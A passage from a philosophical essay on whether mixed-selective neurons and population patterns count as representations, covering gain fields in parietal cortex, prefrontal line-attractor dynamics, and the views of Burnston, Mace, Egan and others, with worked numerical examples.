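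There is a reason, but it lies partly outside the network. The output is useful because the object's direction from the head is the sum of the two quantities that the inputs track. If an animal's arm followed the output, this correspondence would explain why the hand reached the cup. In the river's case, no such outcome depends on the total matching a third quantity. The explanation of the reach is the kind that Shea's account requires, with reaching as the task function. But the philosopher Frances Egan would count only the addition as part of the computational theory and treat the talk of cups and heads as an explanatory gloss.

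Ramsey accepts that the inputs and outputs of a smaller computation can be representations when that computation contributes to a larger one. Locating an object relative to the head is a plausible step in planning a reach. Its inputs then stand for retinal location and eye position, and its output stands for head-centred location. The gain-field units lie between the inputs and the output, so they are neither. We could divide the step in two and treat the units as the output of a first stage that multiplies, but then the worked unit's 0.44 stands for the value of a Gaussian times a sigmoid, which is not a quantity the animal has to deal with. Ramsey's notion therefore lets us count the network's inputs and output as representations, but gives us little reason to count the mixed-selective units between them.

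### Whether the signals arrive in time

In the models, readouts use gain fields by design. A brain could use them to locate objects only if they updated quickly enough after each eye movement. Animals explore a scene with rapid eye movements called saccades, and typically hold their gaze still for about 300 milliseconds between saccades.

Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012) tested the timing in LIP, where many neurons are active before saccades. They flashed a target shortly after a saccade and measured how eye position affected the cells' responses to it. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* reports their finding that the new eye position did not reliably modulate the responses until at least 150 milliseconds after the saccade. In many cells the modulation lagged behind the eye, and gain fields could not explain the behavior of about a third of the cells. Yet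 the monkeys located targets accurately during this period.

If the eyes jump from −5 to 5 and a target then appears at retinal 0, the target is at head-centred 5 and the worked unit should respond at 0.44. If the unit's gain still reflects the old eye position, it responds at 0.16. When every unit lags in this way, the population responds as it normally would to a target at head-centred −5. A monkey that relied on this activity would miss by 10 degrees, the full size of the saccade. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, concludes that LIP gain fields update too slowly to help compute the location of an upcoming saccade's target. Xu and colleagues suggested that the signals might have a different use, such as recalibrating the brain's internal copy of its eye-movement commands.

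Earlier that year, Morris, Kubischik and colleagues (2012) had reached a more favourable view in *Dynamics of Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System*. They recorded 290 neurons in LIP and three other visual areas while two monkeys made saccades in near darkness. For each saccade, they took the average activity of the cells that fired more at the new eye position and subtracted the average activity of those that fired less. The resulting signal began to shift less than 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved and became accurate between 10 and 150 milliseconds after they stopped.

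The signal's errors may be more informative than its speed. People misjudge the location of lights flashed around the time of a saccade, first in the direction of the eye movement and then in the opposite direction. Morris and colleagues simulated an observer who added the neural eye-position signal to the true retinal location. The simulation made errors of the same kind, peaking at about half the size of the saccade. Error data are persuasive when, as here, substituting the neural signal for the true eye position produces the kind of errors people make.

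But the support is indirect, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, because they compared monkeys' neurons with other researchers' measurements of human perception. The fit also depended on an adjustable delay for the visual signal. For one set of human data, the best-fitting delay was negative, as if the visual signal had arrived before the flash. In a second experiment with larger saccades, the signal from their small sample of LIP cells did not shift until after the eyes had moved, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues found.

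The direct replies to Xu and colleagues examine populations rather than single cells. Graf and Andersen (2014) used a statistical decoder to choose among a coarse grid of possible eye positions. According to *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position* (Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg, 2016), the decoder could identify past, current and future eye positions from LIP activity, with no loss of accuracy around saccades. Morris and colleagues then reanalysed 276 of the neurons from the earlier recordings with a linear readout, which they call an "über-neuron". Its output matched the movement of the eyes closely and, when it used LIP cells, accounted for 85% of the variation in eye position over time. With different weights, the same cells gave a signal that led the eyes by 100 milliseconds or lagged behind them by up to 200.

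On this view, the cells that Xu and colleagues found inconsistent are useful, because a readout can exploit their varied timing. Most neurons contributed to each readout, and fairly small changes in the weights were enough to move the signal earlier or later. A search for individual eye-position cells would miss this benefit of mixing.

This result does not refute Xu and colleagues, who measured gain fields, meaning how eye position changes the response to a visual target. Morris and colleagues measured activity in darkness with no target except the point the monkey was looking at. They also averaged over the five starting positions before fitting the readout, so they tested whether it could distinguish eye movements 10 degrees to the right from movements 10 degrees down, not whether it could recover where the eyes were pointing. Successful decoding also does not show that any real neuron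 extracts the signal. Morris and colleagues doubt that anyone would find a neuron devoted to this, since they expect real neurons to combine eye position with many other signals.

The study of visual motion is more directly comparable to the work of Xu and colleagues. In the medial superior temporal area, one of the areas Morris and colleagues recorded from, the new eye position modulated responses to visual stimuli almost as soon as the eyes reached it. Gain fields might therefore be fast enough in one area but too slow in another.

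### A rival explanation of accurate behaviour

Accurate behaviour after a saccade is weak evidence for gain fields if the brain has another way to produce it. Sun and Goldberg (2016), in *Corollary Discharge and Oculomotor Proprioception*, describe two old proposals. Charles Sherrington thought the brain measures eye position and uses that measurement to calculate locations in space. Hermann von Helmholtz thought the brain uses a copy of the command that moves the eyes, called a corollary discharge, to adjust the visual information it already has.

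Both proposals can explain how a monkey looks at two briefly flashed targets in succession. Suppose the eyes start at 0 degrees and the targets flash at 10 and 15 degrees, then disappear. After the first saccade, the second target requires a movement of 5 degrees, though its image fell at 15. A brain that used eye position could store the second target at head-centred 15 and subtract the current eye position of 10. A brain that used corollary discharge could subtract the 10-degree movement from the original retinal location, without ever representing the target relative to the head. Both methods give 5 degrees, so success at the task doesn't show which one the monkey used. Pouget and Sejnowski's model can't perform this task without an added mechanism, because eye movements in the model depend on retinal coordinates.

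Goldberg, who worked with Xu on the 2012 study, also contributed to a more recent corollary-discharge model by Wang, Tsien and colleagues (2025), *A circuit model for transsaccadic space updating and mislocalization*. In the model, receptive fields in LIP and the frontal eye fields shift around the time of a saccade. The researchers use this remapping to explain both why lasting objects appear stable and why people misplace brief flashes. If they are right, these perceptual errors are no longer evidence specifically for the eye-position signals that Morris and colleagues recorded. But a monkey could use both remapping and gain fields, so explaining the errors without gain fields doesn't show that gain fields go unused.

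### How the outcomes bear on representational status

If later neurons do use gain fields to locate targets after each saccade, there would be good reason to say that the population represents head-centred location, because its relation to that location would help explain why the animal's movements succeed. Researchers could test this directly by artificially shifting the eye-position component of the activity and checking whether the monkey misses by the corresponding angle. Even if it did, the single unit would still be one contributor among many, and its content would be harder to state than the population's.

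If the signals become usable only 150 milliseconds after a saccade, they are still usable for about half of a typical fixation. The population could represent head-centred location for a reach that the animal plans while its gaze is steady, even if quick saccades depend on corollary discharge. The timing results would then limit what the representation is used for, but it would still count as a representation.

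The gain-field signal would have a different content if the brain used it to recalibrate the corollary discharge. The brain would compare the two signals and correct the discharge when they disagreed, so the relevant information would be where the eyes had ended up, and the location of a target relative to the head might play no part. This use would also partly meet Miłkowski's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors, because the brain would be treating one signal as evidence that another was wrong.

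The remaining possibility is that nothing downstream depends on the eye-position modulation. A decoder could still recover information from the neurons, and researchers who require only useful information in a usable format would still count them as representations. Researchers who also require the information to be used would not count them as representations of head-centred location, however well the population was organised. This verdict would not apply to the hidden units in Zipser and Andersen's network, which have much the same tuning as the neurons, because the network's output depends on them.

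## Whether to judge the unit or the population

Gain-field neurons were easier to interpret as a layer than one at a time. Perhaps, then, the representational vehicle is a pattern of activity across the whole population rather than a single mixed-selective unit. Much recent neuroscience encourages this view. But a pattern has to meet the job description challenge just as a unit does, and researchers also need a way to tell when they have found the same pattern twice.

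### Motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques, A and F, to judge a cloud of moving red and green dots shown for 750 milliseconds. The monkey looked at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The same dots could require opposite responses in the two contexts, so the monkey had to use one feature and ignore the other. Both monkeys learned to do this well.

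The researchers recorded from 388 single cells, along with 1,014 signals that each combined the spikes of several cells, in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. Most of these units depended on a mixture of motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice. A few depended on only one of the four, but they lay at the edges of a continuum rather than in a separate group.

To separate the variables, the researchers looked for directions in the space of the population's activity. They first used principal component analysis to find the 12 directions that together captured the most variation in activity, and discarded the rest as mostly noise. They then estimated how strongly each unit's firing depended on each variable. The list of these strengths for motion, one per unit, defines a direction in the space, and the same is true for the other variables. The researchers adjusted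 these directions to be at right angles to one another, which gave four "task axes", one each for motion, colour, context and choice.

A made-up population of two units shows how an axis can separate variables that every unit mixes. Both units fire more for rightward motion, but Unit 1 fires more for green and Unit 2 fires less. The table gives their firing relative to a resting rate.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
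|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, green | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, red | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Left, green | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Left, red | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Both units respond to motion and colour, but the sum of their responses depends only on motion and the difference only on colour. The sum is the population's position along a motion axis, and the difference is its position along a colour axis.

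In the monkeys, activity moved gradually along the choice axis while the dots were on the screen, in opposite directions for the two choices. Motion and colour also pushed it along their own axes, whether or not they were relevant. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring pushed activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was using did. So the brain had not filtered out the irrelevant feature before it reached these cells. The evidence was less clear for colour in monkey F, where the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice.

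### One push, two outcomes

To find out how the same motion signal could affect the choice in one context and not in the other, Mante and colleagues used backpropagation to train a recurrent network on a similar task. Every unit received the motion, colour and context inputs, and a single linear readout gave the choice. The training specified the correct output but not how to reach it.

After training, the network had a line attractor for each context, which is a row of states where its activity stays constant when no dots are showing. Each end of the row corresponds to one of the two choices. Evidence moves the network along the row, so its position amounts to a running total of the relevant evidence.

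A brief pulse of motion pushes the activity partly along the line and partly off it, and the activity then settles back onto the line at an angle that depends on context. Suppose the line runs from left to right on a sheet of paper, and a pulse moves the activity one step right and one step up. In the motion context, the activity slides back down and to the right, and ends two steps from where it started. In the colour context, it slides down and to the left, and ends where it started. The researchers describe the angle with a "selection vector", a direction at right angles to the path back to the line.

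Neither the line nor the selection vector belongs to any one unit. If the monkeys' brains work this way, someone who studied the units one by one would miss how the choice comes about.

The recordings alone don't establish that they do. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two kinds of model fit prefrontal activity equally well. In one, context changes the population's internal dynamics, as in the trained network, and in the other it slightly changes the inputs. A single fixed axis for each variable is also a simplification. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, report that each variable occupies several dimensions, and that activity first moves in a roughly straight line as evidence builds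 up and later rotates.

### How many vehicles?

Shea discusses the monkey study in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. For simplicity, he treats the system as having two vehicles. One indicates the context, and the other varies along two dimensions, one for colour and one for motion. The context vehicle determines which dimension drives the choice. He thinks treating the two vehicles as one would explain less, because it would hide how the system performs the task.

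Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, asks why the system should be divided this way rather than into three vehicles, or treated as one vehicle with three dimensions. He argues that nothing in the data favours any of these divisions. The variables are mixed within the cells, and the axes come from an analysis of the whole population, so there are no separate groups of cells to assign separate contents to.

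His larger target is a view he calls algorithmic homuncularism, which combines two claims:

- Each content in the algorithm that explains a capacity has its own physically distinct part of the system as its vehicle.
- Each step in the algorithm corresponds to a causal interaction between those parts.

On this view, the motion evidence, the colour evidence and the context would each have a separate part, and interactions among these parts would produce a choice in a further part. Burnston thinks that mixed selectivity rules out separate parts in populations like this one, and that the claim about their interactions then fails too. He adds that the population has a position on all four axes at every moment, so there is never a stage at which only one content is present.

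The argument about time is the weaker of the two. In the recordings, activity began near the middle of the choice axis and moved outwards while the dots were shown. The motion and colour signals had faded by the time the dots disappeared, but the choice signal persisted. Shea can treat a position near the middle as the absence of a choice, which gives him a rough order of events, though not a sequence of clearly separate steps.

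Shea might also concede that this population can't be divided, and treat it as one step in a longer algorithm whose other steps happen elsewhere in the brain. Burnston replies that this would leave much of the interesting work unexplained, and that other areas mix variables too. The reply has some force, but in the trained network, motion, colour and context signals arrive on separate input lines and mix only inside the network, which shows how the two accounts can be compatible.

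Shea already allows one vehicle to carry two contents along different dimensions, and he and Burnston agree that motion, colour and context each make their own difference to what this population does. They still disagree about whether the system itself determines how many vehicles there are.

### Choosing between rewards

Burnston's second case is the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions about rewards. Some cells there respond to the value of a particular option, while others respond to the value of whichever option the animal chooses. According to one model, the two kinds of cell belong to successive stages, in which the brain first assigns values to the options and then compares them to compute the chosen value.

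Hunt, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Capturing the temporal evolution of choice across prefrontal cortex*, cast doubt on the second stage. As Burnston describes the study, monkeys chose between options that each had a benefit and a cost, such as a delay before the reward. The researchers recorded single cells and local field potentials, which reflect the summed electrical activity of many cells. They applied principal component analysis mainly to the field potentials. The second component measured how fast activity ramped up during a trial, and activity ramped up faster when more valuable options were available. Once the researchers took this component into account, the value of the chosen option no longer helped predict how the single cells fired.

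Suppose, for example, that a cell's firing rate climbs from 10 to 40 spikes a second in every trial, but takes 300 milliseconds when the chosen reward is large and 600 when it is small. At 300 milliseconds, the cell is firing at 40 spikes a second if the reward is large and 25 if it is small. An experimenter who measured only at that moment would conclude that the cell was tuned to chosen value, although its rate makes the same climb every time.

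Burnston considers the objection that such a cell still tracks chosen value through its timing. He answers that tracking isn't enough for algorithmic homuncularism, which needs a separate stage at which chosen value has its own causal role. He is right, and the case is also a good warning about inferring representation from tuning. It less clearly favours populations over single units. The values of particular options still helped to predict the cells' responses after the same correction. *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons during reward-guided choice* (Cavanagh, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) also found a systematic difference among the cells. Those whose activity at rest fluctuated more slowly had stronger correlations with chosen value.

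Rich and Wallis (2016) examined how the population changed during a choice. Burnston reports that their monkeys learned the rewards that went with four pictures, then chose between two of them on each trial. A decoder trained to distinguish the pictures' values showed the population switching back and forth between the values of the two pictures on offer. There were more switches when the values were close, and trials with more switches took longer. Rich and Wallis interpret the switching as deliberation.

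This fits Burnston's claim that the comparison continues right up to the choice rather than happening at a fixed stage. But the population reflected the value of one picture at one moment and the value of the other at the next, which also looks like evidence that the same cells can carry different contents at different times.

### Burnston's criterion

Burnston still thinks vehicles are real. He proposes that a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each of the corresponding variables has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and those effects lead the system to fulfil a task function. The vehicles may overlap completely. In the two-unit example, the sum and the difference could be vehicles for motion and colour even though they consist of the same cells.

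This answers the objection that a mixed-selective population is too tangled to contain any representations. It doesn't yet meet Ramsey's challenge, because a direction in population space can be a mere receptor, just as a neuron can. Any direction is a weighted sum of the units' activity, and a single unit is the case where all the other weights are zero. So if reliable activation by motion isn't enough to make a cell a representation of motion, it isn't enough for a weighted sum of cells either.

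The firing pin's job can be spread across parts in the same way. A gun could have two pins that both move forward when someone pulls the trigger. Tilting the gun moves one pin forward and the other back by the same amount. Each pin's position then depends on both the trigger and the tilt, but the sum of their positions depends only on the trigger. If that sum determines whether the gun fires, it does the job of the original pin and doesn't represent the trigger any more than that pin did.

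Directions are also easier to find than well-tuned cells. When activity is high-dimensional, as it was in the monkeys that remembered sequences of pictures, some weighted sum will separate almost any group of conditions from the rest. Researchers who look for an axis for motion should therefore expect to find one. Ignored motion also moved neural activity along that axis about as far as relevant motion did, which is more informative because it didn't have to happen.

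Gessell, Geib and De Brigard have raised similar doubts about pattern analysis in brain imaging. *Locating representations in the brain*, an introduction to a collection that includes Burnston's paper, summarises their argument that such analyses can't establish what a pattern represents. They think this is difficult even when "represents" means only "covaries with", because features that tend to occur together are hard to separate.

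Burnston's additions to covariation are therefore important. Requiring distinct effects on the dynamics helps, but relays can have those too. In the gun with two pins, for example, the trigger and the tilt have distinct effects. Requiring a task function is more demanding, though a similar pattern occurs outside the mind. Drinking more water and eating more salt affect the kidneys in different ways, and both effects help keep the composition of the blood steady. Burnston limits his criterion to neural systems, but Ramsey would ask why being neural should matter. A single unit can also have a task function, as unit *c* did in the charging robot, so this part of the answer doesn't depend on judging the population instead of the unit.

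Burnston also suggests that the population's structure mirrors the variables in the task. The trained network supports this better than the axes alone do, because its line attractor depends on how its states are arranged. A pulse of relevant evidence moves the state along the line by about the same amount wherever it starts, so neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring totals. If the totals were reassigned to positions at random but the network responded to pulses as before, the next pulse would usually move the state to a position that stood for the wrong total. A thermostat, by contrast, would work just as well with its strip's lengths in a different order. The line also holds its total after the dots have gone, so the total can guide the choice when its target is absent.

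The network's running total is useful only because it corresponds to something outside the network, the dots, and that correspondence explains why the network chooses correctly. The water level in a cistern also keeps a running total, and shuts a valve when it gets high enough, but the valve is there to control the water itself. The line attractor therefore has a good claim to be a representation of the accumulated evidence, and a better one than any single unit. The claim is weaker for the monkeys, because the recordings fit more than one mechanism and nobody in the study pushed the animals' activity along the axes to see what they would choose.

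### When two patterns count as the same

If the vehicle is a pattern, researchers should be able to find that pattern again at another time, in another brain or with another instrument. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that philosophers who regard vehicles as real, such as Burnston and Shea, rely on this re-identification to show that a pattern isn't an artefact. But it is unclear what makes two patterns count as the same. A match might require the same active neurons, the same connections between them or similar firing rates. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because connections differ between brains and change from moment to moment within one brain.

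Even with only two neurons, which of two patterns counts as a repeat of an earlier one can depend on how similarity is measured. Suppose a stimulus produces firing rates of 20 and 10 on Monday, and on Tuesday the experimenter sees one pattern of 40 and 20 and another of 20 and 20. The second pattern is closer to Monday's in distance (10 against about 22). But the first has the same ratio of rates as Monday's, so it lies in exactly the same direction, while the second lies 18 degrees away.

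Mace considers several ways out.

- Better instruments would help only if we already knew that they detected real vehicles, and to check that we would have to compare their results with those of other instruments.
- A lawful link between patterns and behaviour runs into the same circle, since testing the link requires knowing which patterns are vehicles.
- Manipulating a pattern and observing the effects gives evidence that something there has causal powers. But current interventions change many things at once, so they don't identify what has those powers.
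- Classifying patterns by what they do is closer to how neuroscientists proceed. In practice, though, they also rely on the patterns' being similar in structure or location.

Mace thinks neuroscientists cope by coarse-graining, which means ignoring or averaging away details until patterns match. For instance, they smooth spike trains or average across a group of animals. She considers this good scientific practice but doesn't think it shows that the vehicles are real, because it may lump together patterns that the brain treats differently or create patterns that the brain doesn't use.

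In the motion-and-colour study, the researchers recorded most of the units in separate sessions, so the population pattern they analysed never occurred as a whole. They assembled it from averages over correct trials. But when they split the trials at random into two sets, the averages from one set accounted for 94% of the variance in the other in both monkeys, so they had found something stable within each animal. It is less clear that they had found the same vehicle for colour in both, because the colour signal was so different in monkey F.

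Burnston's criterion suggests a better reply than any on Mace's list, although Burnston doesn't put it this way. Two patterns can count as the same state of a vehicle if they make the same difference to what the system does next. In the two-unit example, the rates are 2 and 0 in one pattern and 0 and 2 in the other. A readout that adds the units gets 2 in both cases, so it treats the patterns as the same signal, rightward motion, while a readout that subtracts one unit from the other gets 2 and −2 and treats them as different. The readout therefore determines the right measure of similarity, so we can't choose the measure freely once we have specified the readout.

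For the trained network, this settles a good deal, because researchers can inspect the readout's weights. It settles less for the monkeys, because nobody has identified their readouts, and comparing two brains would still require a way to match their readouts. So Mace has identified a serious gap in the evidence. Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes the indeterminacy as a shortcoming in our knowledge. That leaves open the possibility that there are real vehicles to find, though she takes the indeterminacy as a good reason to be a pragmatist about them. The problem also gives no reason to go back to single neurons, since, as she points out, a neuron's spikes, its firing rate and the growth of its branches are all candidate vehicles too.

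### What is left for the single unit

A unit can be part of a vehicle without being one. Unit 1 in the table is an example. A readout that used unit 1 alone to detect motion would get 2 for right and green, −2 for left and red, and 0 for the other two stimuli, so it could judge the direction for only half of them. The sum of units 1 and 2 gives the direction for all four because unit 2 cancels the effect of colour on unit 1. The sum's relation to motion explains the readout's success, and unit 1 contributes to that explanation only together with unit 2. Unit 1 contributes to the colour readout in the same way.

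Most units in the trained network are probably in this position. Each helps determine where the population's activity lies on the line attractor, but no unit's own tuning explains why the network chooses correctly. Saying that such a unit "represents a bit of motion and a bit of colour" adds little to saying how strongly its activity depends on each.

A unit can also be a vehicle by itself, as *c* was in the charging robot. The explanation of the robot's success didn't depend on other units cancelling part of what *c* responded to. Mixed selectivity doesn't prevent this, and the same unit could be a vehicle by itself for one readout and a small part of a pattern for another. Burnston's criterion allows both, since it lets vehicles overlap and doesn't set a minimum size.

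Some units are neither vehicles themselves nor parts of one. If no later process gives a unit any weight, or if its effects cancel out wherever its activity goes, it is not part of a vehicle for those processes, however well it responds to the task. An analysis of the whole population can hide such units, because regression assigns a unit a place on the motion axis whenever its firing depends on motion, whether or not any later process uses it.

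## Whether the verdict states a fact or a convenient description

People who agree about everything a unit does can still disagree about whether it represents anything. Frances Egan thinks there may be no further fact for them to disagree about. In her view, a unit's causes and effects and the mathematical function it computes are matters of fact, but its content is a description theorists choose to suit what they are trying to explain. If she is right, the difficulty of saying what a mixed-selective unit is about comes more from how we describe the unit than from the unit itself.

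### What Egan keeps and what she gives up

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, sums up her 2025 book in three claims:

- To treat a brain state as a representation, a theorist need not assume any special relation between the state and what it is about.
- Content is not essential to the state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- Theorists always have pragmatic reasons for the contents they attribute.

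Egan developed this view in several earlier papers, including ones from 2014 and 2020. As Heemskerk (2025) explains in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, she separates the "theory proper" of a cognitive capacity from a "gloss" on it. The theory proper has three parts:

- the mathematical function that the system computes
- the algorithms, structures and processes involved in computing it
- an "ecological component", which typically describes what the internal states reliably covary with in the system's normal surroundings

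Egan holds that these parts are enough to explain the system's successes and its occasional failures. The gloss adds a content, such as "edge" or "face", to show how the theory bears on the ability researchers set out to explain.

Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, part of the visual system takes in the light intensities across the retina and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which smooths the image and measures how sharply intensity changes from place to place. Egan treats the claim that the system computes this function as part of the theory proper, and the claim that its output represents edges as a gloss.

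Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the two mappings that a computational theory needs. A realization function picks out the physical states that serve as vehicles, and an interpretation function pairs those vehicles with the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function. Egan is a realist about vehicles, algorithms and computation, but she denies that any further relation ties a vehicle to one particular thing in the world.

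Egan's case rests partly on indeterminacy. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's example of a toad whose neurons respond to small moving things. Someone who wants to know how the toad's visual system evolved might say that the neurons represent food. Someone who wants to know how it works now might say that they represent moving wormlike stimuli. Egan thinks each description is defensible for its purpose and neither is the correct one.

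Orlandi replies that being unable to say exactly what the neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that we choose what they represent. Some contents are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works and where the toad lives. This is a fair objection to the inference from "several contents fit" to "no content is a fact". But it doesn't address Egan's other argument, that the explanation is complete before anyone mentions content.

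### A unit with a caption and a unit without one

The gain-field unit in the worked example multiplies a bell-shaped curve of retinal location by an S-shaped curve of eye position. On Egan's account, the theory proper would include this product, the cells and connections that compute it, and the fact that one input covaries with retinal location and the other with eye position. It would predict a response of 0.27 when the inputs are 10 and −5. A theorist could then add the gloss "something near 10 degrees right of gaze, with the eyes not far to the left".

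Now suppose an engineer puts an identical circuit into a robot with a jointed arm. One input follows the angle of the elbow and the other the angle of the upper arm. If the arm moves in a single plane, these angles add up to the direction of the forearm, so the whole layer is as useful as before. The unit still gives 0.27 for 10 and −5. Its mathematical description is the same in both systems, but a gloss about eyes would be absurd in the robot. Cases like this lead Egan to call content inessential.

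Heemskerk reports Ramsey's reply that the mathematical function can change with the surroundings too. Cortical cells adjust to the statistics of their inputs, so cells moved to another system might stop computing the product. Egan can accept this, because her test is whether a change makes a difference to the system itself. She argues that a change in the function always does, while a change in content need not.

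A random unit can have an equally exact description. Let *P* be 1 for picture A and 0 for picture B, *R* be 1 for the associative rule and 0 for the matching rule, and *W* be 1 for a large reward and 0 for a small one. With weights that happen to be 0.7, −1.3 and 0.4, and negative totals set to zero, the unit computes:

response = max(0, 0.7*P* − 1.3*R* + 0.4*W*)

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
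| Picture A, matching rule, large reward | 1.1 |
| Picture A, matching rule, small reward | 0.7 |
| Picture B, matching rule, large reward | 0.4 |
| All five other conditions | 0 |

Nothing is vague here, because the function is simpler than the gain-field unit's and the table gives the covariations in full. But the unit has no obvious natural description. "Picture A or a large reward, and especially both, provided the rule is matching" only repeats the table in words and doesn't connect the unit to anything the monkey needs to do.

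On Egan's account, then, the random unit lacks only a useful description of what it is about. According to Mace and Roskies, she counts a causal structure as a vehicle because it helps compute a mathematical function. Both units do that if a readout relies on them. The random unit can therefore be a vehicle even if nobody can say what it is about, just as a rock has a shape even if the shape has no name.

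Theorists choose how to describe a gain-field unit, but the facts make some descriptions much more informative than others. An experimenter can predict most of the unit's responses from a few measurements, and whether those predictions are right doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

### Whether this answers the job description challenge

Ramsey asks how a state's content is relevant to what the state does in its system. Egan sets this challenge aside by replying, in effect, that content about the environment isn't relevant. She agrees with Ramsey that a causal account of a receptor leaves nothing for content to explain, but she would extend this to the map-like states that he accepts as representations. According to *CLEA Invites*, a PhilEvents announcement of a talk on her book, content still has an explanatory role on her account, but not the one that realists give it.

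Egan's account is more helpful on what she calls mathematical content, the numbers that the interpretation function assigns to a system's states. This content is relevant to the unit's job because the unit computes the product. But a firing pin with a safety catch also computes a product, because it strikes only if the trigger and the catch are both at 1. If mathematical content is enough to meet the job description challenge, the firing pin meets it too.

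Orlandi doubts that mathematical content is really content. Egan compares it to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has no meaningful relation to the number seven. We just use the number to locate its mass on a scale. By the same reasoning, Orlandi suggests, a cell whose state we map to 0.27 doesn't represent 0.27. Egan could distinguish the cell from the pin by saying that we need the multiplication to understand how a monkey might locate a cup, but not to understand a gun. That is plausible, but it explains why theorists describe the cell as computing without identifying a job that the cell has and the pin lacks.

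Some critics think Egan's position is unstable. If representations do no more than this, she seems to agree with eliminativists, who think the brain has none. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that deflating the notion removes the main motive for positing representations. If being a representation amounts to something more, a realist could define representation to include it.

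Egan's dispute with Shea is narrower. She has objected that his account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves content explaining nothing. The two could agree about everything that happens in the robot that stays out of its charging bay when two lamps are lit. Both would mention the readout's arithmetic, the unit's correlation with the lamps, and the link between the lamps and the power. Shea thinks a correlation that explains success in this way fixes content. Egan already includes the correlation in her ecological component and sees nothing left for content to explain.

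### Fictions, simplifications and points of view

Fictionalists consider talk of representation a useful pretence. Orlandi compares it to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Mark Sprevak examined fictionalism about neural representations in a 2013 paper. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, explains that a fictionalist makes sense of neuroscience through a story in which neural activity represents things, though in reality it need not. A fictionalist could say that it is useful to pretend that the gain-field unit represents something, but not that the random unit does.

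If representations are fictions, they can't cause behavior, yet scientists treat them as causes. Richmond notes that Sprevak, like Ramsey, appeals to causal powers in discussing realism. Egan avoids this difficulty because, on her account, the vehicles are real and cause behavior, and only the description of what they are about depends on us.

Other philosophers ask what role the concept of representation has in cognitive science. Richmond reads Dimitri Coelho Mollo's defence of pragmatism about content (2020) this way. On this approach, "the cell represents the rule" is worth saying if it helps researchers connect a mechanism to a capacity.

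Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, agrees with much of Egan's book and has long suspected that something is wrong with trying to explain aboutness in purely natural terms. Her own book, *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), is about how neuroscientists simplify the brain in order to study it. If talk of representation is one of these simplifications, it should leave out details that don't matter for the purpose at hand. "This layer represents where things are relative to the head" leaves out such details for thousands of gain-field cells. A sentence about what the random unit represents is about as long as the unit's table of responses, so it leaves out almost nothing.

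Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, have a more direct argument that researchers help to determine content, and it starts from mixed-selective populations. Their main case is the prefrontal recordings by Mante and colleagues, in which one population's activity tracked both motion and colour. The argument runs:

1. Neuroscientists treat a single population state as representing several distinct things.
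2. Representation is exclusive. To represent motion is to represent only motion, since a state that represents red is in error whenever it responds to something else.
3. So a state can have two contents only relative to two different factors, such as two tasks or two downstream effects.
4. Nature supplies both factors together and doesn't select either one alone.
5. Researchers select one by attending to it, so their interests partly constitute the content.

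They use marriage as a comparison. A person can be legally married to one spouse in one country and to another in a second country, and each marriage is exclusive relative to its country.

The comparison also shows what is wrong with step 4. The first marriage is valid under the first country's law even if nobody is thinking about that country. Similarly, a population could represent motion for a readout that adds its units and colour for a readout that subtracts them, even if no researcher attends to either. The researcher's interest determines which content appears in the paper. Step 2 is also doubtful, because a weather map can represent both temperature and rainfall and be right about one but wrong about the other. Hacohen and Vishne themselves allow that a population might misrepresent one feature while correctly representing another.

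The argument is stronger as an account of current practice. Nobody has identified the readouts in the monkeys, so researchers have to choose which relations to focus on before they know which ones the brain uses.

### Can a theory leave content out?

Mace and Roskies argue against Egan that researchers can't find the vehicles in her account without using content. An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with a variable, provisionally treats the activity as representing that variable, and then revises the vehicle, the content and the proposed function together. The vehicle may change from a single cell to a population, or from firing rates to the timing of spikes. Mace and Roskies think it is artificial to place content outside the theory, since content guides every step.

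For example, without motion as a variable, Mante and colleagues would have had no reason to pick out the motion axis in the prefrontal recordings over any other direction.

But Egan can accept this. Her ecological component already includes facts about covariation, so an experimenter can find the axis through its covariation with motion without claiming that the axis is about motion. And something can be indispensable for finding a mechanism without being part of the finished description of it. Mace and Roskies grant that a complete theory might not need content, but they object to judging a science only by its finished theory. Their argument is therefore better evidence about how neuroscientists work than about what is in the brain.

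Heemskerk tries to answer Egan on her own terms by finding a theory that distinguishes two states by their content even though they compute the same function. He uses a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the variation among them to 25 dimensions of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. Any face can then be described by 50 numbers. Each cell's response fits a dot product, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In some cells most of the weight is on shape, and in others it is on appearance.

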